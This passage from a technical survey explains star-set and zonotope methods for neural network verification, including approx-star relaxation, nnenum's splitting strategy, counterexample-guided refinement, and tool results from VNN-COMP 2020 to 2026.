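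A relaxed star is more likely to miss a proof of robustness when the class scores are close. In Tumlin and colleagues' test on MNIST-ResNet-8, the relaxed star proved every image robust, so tighter bounds could not have improved the result. On a network with narrow margins between classes, the same relaxation factor could change many results from "robust" to "unknown".

### When a relaxed star is looser than DeepPoly

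A full approx-star is never looser than DeepPoly because its bounds for each neuron lie inside DeepPoly's. A relaxed star no longer has this guarantee. Take the neuron h₁ = ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1], followed by

h₃ = ReLU(h₁ + 0.2) and the output y = h₃ − h₁.

Since h₁ is never negative, h₃ is always active and y is always 0.2. DeepPoly with slope 0 gives h₁ the range [0, 1], which is enough to show that h₃ is stable and that y is exactly 0.2.

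The zonotope's range for h₁ is [−0.5, 1], so the estimate for the input of h₃ is [−0.3, 1.2]. If a relaxed star skips the LPs for this neuron, it treats h₃ as unstable and gives it a variable γ with

γ ≤ 0.8(h₁ + 0.5).

The output can then be as large as 0.4 − 0.2h₁, which is 0.4 at h₁ = 0. If outputs above 0.3 are unsafe, DeepPoly proves the property and the relaxed star returns "unknown". With the pre-filter alone, the verifier would solve an LP for h₃, find the minimum of 0.2, and obtain the exact result.

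Taking the estimates from DeepPoly's back-substitution instead of a zonotope avoids this problem. Choi and colleagues did this for sigmoid and tanh networks in their RStar method. Its most precise version, RStar4, keeps up to four constraints per neuron, as the full star method does, but gets all the neuron bounds from back-substitution. On their image classifiers, RStar4 was on average 51 times faster than the full star and proved up to 40% more images robust than DeepPoly did. The full star proved at most 17% more images robust than RStar4 did on the MNIST networks.

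The constraints account for much of RStar4's precision. RStar0, a version that keeps only the output range of each neuron, ran up to 3,528 times faster than the full star but was the least precise method in the test. On a small sigmoid network for CIFAR-10 images, at a perturbation of 0.014, it proved only two cases.

### Removing predicate variables

To make the remaining LPs smaller, the verifier has to remove predicate variables, which is occasionally possible without any loss of precision. Suppose a neuron's variable β affects only neurons that turn out to be inactive. Their rows in the basis matrix become zero, so no coordinate of the star depends on β any more. If β also appears only in the three constraints of its own triangle, the verifier can delete the variable and those constraints. Every α in the predicate has at least one β that satisfies the triangle, so the deletion adds no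 points to the star.

Usually, though, other neurons still depend on β. The verifier can merge several variables into one error term per neuron, as ModelStar does with weight errors, but the star then loses the relations between neurons that shared a variable. In a layer of 50 neurons, merging could replace 1,000 variables with 50. The verifier also has to drop the constraints on the merged variables, including their triangles, and keep only their ranges. Merging therefore loses the least precision when the variables have little influence on the layer.

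### Keeping some neurons exact

Triangle area can also determine which neurons to relax. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, use hybrid zonotopes. These sets can have linear equality constraints, and some of their variables can take only the values −1 and 1. Such a binary variable can encode whether a ReLU is on or off, so a hybrid zonotope can represent an unstable neuron exactly, without a triangle.

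Too many binary variables make the set hard to use, so Zhang and Xu let the user limit their number. Their method ranks the unstable neurons from all layers and time steps by triangle area, then relaxes enough of them to stay within the limit. If the limit allows only one binary variable for the two earlier neurons with ranges [−0.1, 2] and [−1, 1], using it for the second neuron removes a triangle of area 0.5 and leaves one of area 0.1.

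A high enough limit makes the result exact. The method is more precise than approx-star, but optimising over the set becomes a mixed-integer problem. With 20 binary variables, a solver may have to check about a million on-off patterns in the worst case. Zhang and Xu use CROWN to compute the neurons' ranges without LPs. Looser ranges can make a neuron's triangle appear larger than it is and so distort the ranking.

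### Computing exact bounds more efficiently

A verifier can also keep all its bounds exact with less work per neuron. All LPs for one layer have the same constraints, so a program can prepare these once and solve the LPs as a batch. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes n2v, a Python successor to NNV with a batched LP pipeline built on the open-source solver HiGHS. Batching loses no precision because each LP still has the same solution. It reduces overhead, but the number of predicate variables still determines how hard each LP is.

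NNV still ran its star methods entirely on CPUs in that competition. Ladner and colleagues report that it used a GPU only for conformal prediction. NNV usually tried a relaxed star first, then a pre-filtered star if that failed.

For networks with few inputs, a verifier can avoid LPs altogether by storing the corners of each set and evaluating every neuron at all of them. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) uses such a representation for exact analysis and adds an over-approximation that discards safe parts of the search early. This addition made the analysis five times faster and halved its memory use.

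A box with five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, has only 32 corners, but a box for a digit image with 784 varying pixels has about 10²³⁶. Triangle relaxation would produce too many corners to list even with few inputs, because every relaxed neuron adds a dimension to the polytope and usually more corners. An LP solver can search such a polytope without listing its corners.

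## nnenum and the verification competitions: star relaxation combined with splitting

When approx-star returns "unknown", a verifier can split the problem and rerun the analysis on each part. Splitting on the sign of a neuron's input removes that neuron's triangle and can shrink the triangles in later layers, and enough splits make the analysis exact. Tight bounds from LPs settle more parts without further splits, but bounds that are faster to compute allow the verifier to analyse many more parts in the same time.

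### How nnenum combines zonotopes, stars and splits

For each unstable ReLU, a verifier can either split the star or relax the neuron with a triangle. Bak pointed out in 2020 that neither choice is always best and proposed combining them. The result is the verifier nnenum, short for "neural network enumeration", which Bak (2021), in *nnenum*, describes as fast abstractions refined by ReLU splitting. For each part of the problem, the search goes through up to three steps:

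1. It passes the set through the network as a zonotope, which needs no LPs. If the result avoids the unsafe set, this part is finished.
2. Otherwise it repeats the analysis with a star, using LPs and a triangle for each unstable neuron.
3. If the star still overlaps the unsafe set, it splits on one unstable neuron and treats the two halves as new parts.

The search is complete because every split leaves fewer neurons to relax, so if it continues long enough, no triangles remain and the star is exact. In the code's README, Bak adds that nnenum uses three types of zonotope, processes the parts in parallel and can run attack algorithms alongside the search to find counterexamples. In 2023 the developers added DeepPoly-style bounds, with one lower and one upper line per neuron, as another level that needs little computation, as Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) report in *The Fourth International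 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*.

Bak found that refining an abstraction only where it fails, a standard idea in formal verification, makes the search slower when applied directly to neural networks, because over-approximation errors cascade from layer to layer. The verifier can spend a long time on a large star without proving anything, and still have to split.

### One split and its effect on later triangles

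The network for the maximum of two numbers shows both the cascade and its repair. Let x and y lie in [0, 1], and let the first layer compute m = y + ReLU(x − y), which equals max(x, y). Now add a second layer with two neurons,

g = ReLU(m − 1.2) and h = ReLU(m − 0.8),

and let the output be g + h. Since m never exceeds 1, g is always 0 and the output is at most 0.2. Suppose outputs of 0.3 or more are unsafe, so the property is true.

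The zonotope gives m the range [0, 1.5]. Both neurons in the second layer then appear unstable, with input ranges of [−1.2, 0.3] and [−0.8, 0.7], and the output can reach 1. The star does no better, because its LPs give the same ranges and it contains the point x = y = 1 with 0.5 for the first ReLU, g = 0.3 and h = 0.7. Both methods return "unknown".

nnenum would now split on the first neuron. In the half with x ≥ y, ReLU(x − y) is exactly x − y, so m = x and its range is [0, 1]. This has two effects on the second layer:

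- The input of g now ranges over [−1.2, −0.2]. The neuron is inactive, and its triangle disappears.
- The input of h now ranges over [−0.8, 0.2]. The neuron is still unstable, but the area of its triangle falls from 0.28 to 0.08.

The remaining triangle gives h ≤ 0.2x, so the output is at most 0.2 and this half is safe. In the half with x ≤ y, the first ReLU outputs 0, m equals y, and the same bounds hold. The star before the split had five predicate variables and 13 constraints. A star for either half needs only three variables and eight constraints, so splitting can also make the LPs smaller.

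Neither half needs an LP. Once the first neuron's sign is fixed, the zonotope also bounds m to [0, 1] and the output to at most 0.2. This is why nnenum starts each new part with the faster zonotope analysis, even when that analysis has just failed on the larger set.

The search ends with two parts. An exact analysis would also split each half at m = 0.8 and end with four parts, because h can be on or off in either half. The relaxation avoids those splits because the property doesn't depend on exactly how h behaves.

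The choice of which neuron to split matters. If the verifier split on h first, it would finish the half with m ≤ 0.8 immediately, but in the half with m ≥ 0.8 the star could still reach m = 1.5 and an output of 1. The split would remove the triangle of h but not the error that caused the problem.

### What splitting and relaxation contributed on ACAS Xu

Before nnenum combined the two methods, Bak and colleagues tested exact search alone on properties 1 to 4 for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a ten-minute limit for each of the 180 cases.

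| Version of the exact search | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Layer by layer | About 90 |
| One path at a time (depth-first) | About 120 |
| Depth-first, with a zonotope filter and sample points | About 145 |
| All improvements, 12 threads | 180 |

Depth-first search helped mainly on false properties, because it can reach an unsafe output before exploring the other paths. Sample points reduce the number of LPs the verifier has to solve. Each star carries one concrete point, which the verifier passes through the network along with the set. If a neuron is positive at that point, the verifier only has to find its minimum over the set. If the minimum is at least zero, the neuron is active, and if it is negative, the neuron takes both signs. One LP is therefore enough unless the sample value is exactly zero.

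After a split, the verifier can also shrink the zonotope filter without an LP by considering only the new constraint. On the unit square, for example, x + y ≤ 0.5 limits both variables to [0, 0.5]. Solving LPs with all the accumulated constraints could give a smaller box, but using only the new constraint was faster overall on these networks.

Relaxation alone did much worse. NNV's approx-star proved 68 cases, all of which were also easy for the exact search. The largest time difference was 1.2 seconds for approx-star against 3.1 seconds for exact analysis, so Bak and colleagues concluded that a single over-approximated set brings little benefit on these networks.

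That conclusion depends on having a fast exact implementation. With NNV's exact method, VeriVITAL needed 1,371 seconds for property 3 on all 45 networks, compared with 52 seconds for approx-star. For property 4, the times were 470 and 19 seconds. Approx-star left more than a quarter of the true cases unproven in that experiment, but it was about 25 times faster.

For properties 5 to 10, each defined on a single network, Bak and colleagues compared the improved exact search with Neurify, a verifier that combines interval-based bounds with splitting. Times are in seconds, and a dash means the method did not finish.

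| Property | nnenum, exact mode | Neurify | NNV, exact mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 12 | 671 |
| 6, both parts | 143 | 4 | 13,842 |
| 7 (false) | 5,948 | 804 | – |
| 8 (false) | 0.7 | 64 | – |
| 9 | 88 | 393 | 12,576 |
| 10 | 12 | 1 | 457 |

Neurify's loose bounds are enough when the outputs stay far from the unsafe set, while an exact search has to explore every path however far away that set is. On property 9, the exact search was faster than Neurify. But NNV explored as many paths as nnenum on that property and took 143 times as long, so much of the apparent difference between methods comes from their implementations.

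The combined version entered the first verification competition in 2020. According to Bak, it was the only tool to settle every ACAS Xu case, and each took under 10 seconds. The 186 cases included the six from properties 5 to 10, so the time fell to under 10 seconds from 88 seconds for property 9 and from more than an hour and a half for property 7. These gains don't measure the triangle relaxation alone, because the combined version also had more types of zonotope and an attack search. The attack search may explain the result for property 7, which is false. Still, the single star had failed on most of these problems and the exact search had needed minutes for some of them, so alternating between abstraction and splitting was clearly better than using either alone.

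### Refinement guided by a false counterexample

When a relaxed star overlaps the unsafe set, the LP solver returns a point in the overlap, and the verifier can run the network on the corresponding input. If the real output is unsafe, the property is false. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, meaning the relaxation created it, and it contains information about where the error arose.

In the example with two layers, the LP solution had x = y = 1. The real output there is 0.2, so this counterexample is spurious. Comparing each neuron's value in the LP solution with the ReLU of its own input gives:

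| Neuron | Input in the LP solution | Output in the LP solution | ReLU of that input |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| g | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| h | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Only the first-layer neuron has the wrong output, since the second layer computed correctly from a value of m that cannot occur. Splitting on the first neuron proves the property, while splitting on h would have left the error in place.

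This method is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). Link's bachelor's thesis at RWTH Aachen University applies it to star sets. The analysis starts with over-approximated steps and makes a step exact if it introduced a counterexample. The method is complete and can be faster than exact analysis alone. It also covers four other piecewise linear activation functions, including the leaky ReLU and the unit step.

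Such a method needs to control each neuron separately. In *pyNeVer*, a framework for training and verifying networks, each neuron has its own refinement level. For a ReLU, level zero gives the relaxation and every other level gives the exact split, so one layer can contain both. According to the NeVerTools documentation, NeVer2, whose ACAS Xu results helped check NNV's, offers two algorithms. One uses stars and LPs, and the other adds an abstraction-refinement search and symbolic interval propagation, which finds bounds with less computation.

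The comparison is rarely as clear in a large network as in the example. Many neurons may have wrong outputs at once, and a large error matters little if the later layers give it a small weight. The solver may also return a different spurious point after each split. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses spurious counterexamples within branch and bound to choose the next neuron to split.

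### Tighter bounds or more splits

A slower, tighter analysis saves time overall only if it avoids enough splits. If every part needs splitting down to a depth of 15, the search handles 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 parts. If tighter bounds settle every part at depth 10, it handles only 2,047, so the tighter analysis saves time as long as it takes less than 32 times as long per part. If it saves only one level of splits, it has to take less than about twice as long per part.

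In the small two-layer network, the star gave the same bounds as the zonotope, so solving its LPs wasted time. In the earlier network with one input, the zonotope would need a split to prove that y₂ never falls below −0.1, but the star proves it without one.

In *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) tested this trade-off in their verifier by comparing ordinary zonotopes with constrained zonotopes, which add linear constraints on the variables, as stars do. On ACAS Xu, where proofs take longer, the constrained version was faster overall because its extra precision outweighed its extra work per part. On LinearizeNN, a set of networks with four inputs, ordinary zonotopes were slightly faster. Hybrid zonotopes, which are more precise still, proved hardly any more properties on LinearizeNN and did worse on ACAS Xu.

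The choice of what to split can matter more than the tightness of the bounds. The LinearizeNN networks can have up to 500 unstable neurons but have only four inputs. One version of PyRAT that split on neurons settled just 19 of the 60 properties within a minute each. Splitting the input box avoids having to split on so many neurons, and most neurons become stable once the box is small enough. For an image with thousands of pixels, splitting on neurons is the better choice, because halving every input range once would produce more boxes than any search could handle.

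GPUs speed up the quick bounds from back-substitution far more than they speed up LP solving. A tight analysis therefore has to avoid many more splits on a GPU than on a CPU to be worthwhile.

### The star-based tools in VNN-COMP 2026

The yearly competition VNN-COMP runs many tools on the same problems under time limits. The 2026 regular track, described by Ladner and colleagues, had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems in total. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportional share, so a perfect score was 2,400.

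Four of the entries used star sets:

- NNV looks for a counterexample among sample inputs, then tries relaxed stars, pre-filtered stars and, where possible, exact analysis. The developers choose the starting point separately for each benchmark.
- n2v, its Python successor, offers exact and over-approximate stars as well as zonotopes and boxes. It also searches for counterexamples with gradient-based attacks.
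- nnenum still combined zonotopes, stars and splits. Its developers had reduced the memory needed for convolutional layers and added some support for residual connections, which carry values past one or more layers.
- vibecheck, also from Bak's group, combines stars and zonotopes with bound propagation, slope optimisation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. Doug Wehbe and Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8.

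Two other tools are useful for comparison. α,β-CROWN combines slope optimisation with branch and bound on a GPU. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline by Konstantin Kaulen, never splits. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them settles the problem.

| Tool | Score | Proved safe | Counterexamples | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
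| vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |

The proved-safe counts are more informative about relaxations than the scores, because attacks or sampling can find a counterexample without any relaxation. n2v found counterexamples for almost two thirds of the problems it solved. nnenum had the lowest score of these six tools but proved more properties than n2v or SuperSimple.

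nnenum's low score has two causes. It took part in only 13 benchmarks and received no points for the rest. It also lost points for 58 results that the organisers counted as incorrect, a category that includes missing counterexamples. On SafeNLP, a sentence-classification benchmark, it solved 841 problems, but 54 such results cut its score there from 77.9 to 2.9. If all 58 had been "unknown" instead, its total would have been about 617. It would still have finished eleventh of thirteen, so the benchmarks it skipped, and those on which it solved little, cost it more than the penalties did.

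In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues ranked NNV fifth and nnenum sixth of seven tools, and the two swapped places under an alternative scoring scheme. In 2026, NNV was fifth again, and nnenum fell to eleventh because five new entrants (vibecheck, Bright, n2v, SuperSimple and ACT) placed above it. All seven tools from 2025 returned, and nnenum was still sixth among them. The two years' scores are not comparable, since the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24 and the organisers tightened the rules for accepting counterexamples.

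The teams could choose between machines of equal cost. nnenum and SuperSimple used one with 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, while α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NNV and n2v used one with 32 cores and a GPU. NNV's star computations run only on the processor, so they gained little from the GPU and had half as many cores as nnenum's.

### Proofs on individual benchmarks

The table gives the number of properties each tool proved safe. A dash means that Ladner and colleagues list no result for that tool on that benchmark.

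| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck | NNV | n2v | nnenum | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 139 | 130 | 80 | 139 | 54 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 53 | 59 | 14 |
| SafeNLP | 30 | 418 | 418 | 254 | 161 | 262 | 161 |
| MalBeWare | About 4,000 | 121 | 121 | 119 | 40 | 79 | 120 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 127 | 125 | 93 | 0 | – | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 139 | 139 | 80 | 0 | – | 0 |
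| VGG16 | About 150,000 | 18 | 16 | – | – | – | – |

On ACAS Xu, nnenum proved all 139 safe cases and found 44 of the 47 counterexamples, but it lost 150 points for one incorrect result, which put it behind NNV. NNV proved 130 safe cases, almost twice the 68 that its approx-star method proved on nearly the same problems in 2020. The difference probably comes mostly from the exact analysis that NNV runs at the end of its sequence of methods.

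SuperSimple's 54 proofs are the closest the results come to measuring relaxation without splitting. NNV's approx-star proved 61 cases for properties 3 and 4 alone, and NeVer2's may have proved 75. A lead for the star agrees with the theory, because α-CROWN can at best match a star whose bounds all come from LPs. But the size of the lead is uncertain, because the experiments are years apart and may not have used identical input sets. Relaxation alone leaves about half of the safe ACAS Xu cases unproved, and adding splitting proves all of them.

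Stars had less of an advantage in running time. On the first 45 ACAS Xu problems in the published list, which are all safe, nnenum took 1 to 78 seconds each, and 10 seconds or more on 16 of them. vibecheck took 3 to 5 seconds on each, and PyRAT, which ran zonotopes on a GPU, took 1 to 3. nnenum was the fastest of all the tools on the first problem, at 0.99 seconds, but its times grew much more on the harder ones.

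SafeNLP uses one small network with about 4,000 parameters, which should suit star methods. n2v and SuperSimple both proved 161 properties, as expected if the star and well-optimised slopes give nearly the same bounds. With splitting, nnenum proved 262 and α,β-CROWN proved 418. The time limit averaged 20 seconds per problem, so search speed mattered even on a network this small.

MalBeWare, a malware-classification benchmark, gives the clearest evidence that precision was not the bottleneck. SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 safe properties without splitting. A full approx-star would be at least as precise, yet nnenum proved only 79 and n2v only 40. They must have failed on the others for a practical reason, such as time, memory or a restriction in the program. If every input varies, a star for these networks has about 4,000 predicate variables before the first ReLU.

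NNV's counts on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet need more caution. It has 93 and 80 "safe" results there, while SuperSimple and n2v have none. NNV can also use conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee, and the tables don't separate its "safe" results by method. Some or all of these 173 results, a sixth of NNV's total, may therefore not be proofs in the way α,β-CROWN's are.

Neither NNV nor nnenum has a result on VGG16, although their developers list the benchmark among those they entered. Ladner and colleagues leave out tools that timed out on every problem. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties. The sparse-storage experiments showed that stars can analyse this network when few neurons are unstable, but neither tool did so within the competition's time limits.

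SuperSimple's total also needs correcting because it includes 31 proofs on the SAT ReLU benchmark, where the tool produced all 14 of its incorrect results. Without those proofs, its total is 513, about a quarter of α,β-CROWN's 1,982. The rest of the gap comes from splitting and the other refinements, along with networks that the minimal tool may have failed to process.

These results support the view that quickly computed bounds with fast splitting have won. Ladner and colleagues reach the same conclusion, noting that the best tools again used bound propagation with branch and bound on GPUs. Similarly, vibecheck, the new tool from Bak's group, uses a GPU search and proved almost three times as many properties as the group's earlier star-based verifier with splitting. But vibecheck still includes stars, and the results don't separate their contribution from that of its other methods. Even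 α,β-CROWN supplements quickly computed bounds with cutting planes, which tighten its relaxation, and with mixed-integer programming on smaller networks.

### When the whole set matters

The competition rewards one answer per property, either a proof or a single counterexample. But if a network is unsafe on part of its input set, an engineer may want to know which part, so they can retrain the network or restrict its use.

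Exact star analysis can provide this because each final star still has the original inputs among its predicate variables. In the two-layer example, suppose outputs of 0.1 or more are unsafe, so the property is false. A verifier can stop after finding one bad input, such as x = 1 and y = 0. The exact analysis ends with four stars, and two of them contain unsafe outputs. Adding the unsafe inequality to their predicates leaves these inputs:

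x ≥ y and x ≥ 0.9, or y ≥ x and y ≥ 0.9.

The network is therefore unsafe exactly when at least one input is 0.9 or more, a region that covers 19% of the square. NNV can do this kind of analysis and plot the result.

A relaxed star gives an outer estimate of this region. Before any split, the star in the example allows an output of up to (x + y + 1)/3, although the network itself outputs at most 0.2. That bound is above 0.1 everywhere on the square, so the estimate excludes no inputs. After one split on the first neuron, the output is at most 0.2 max(x, y), and the verifier can rule out every input with both x and y below 0.5. A few splits can therefore make a relaxed star useful for locating unsafe inputs long before the analysis is exact.
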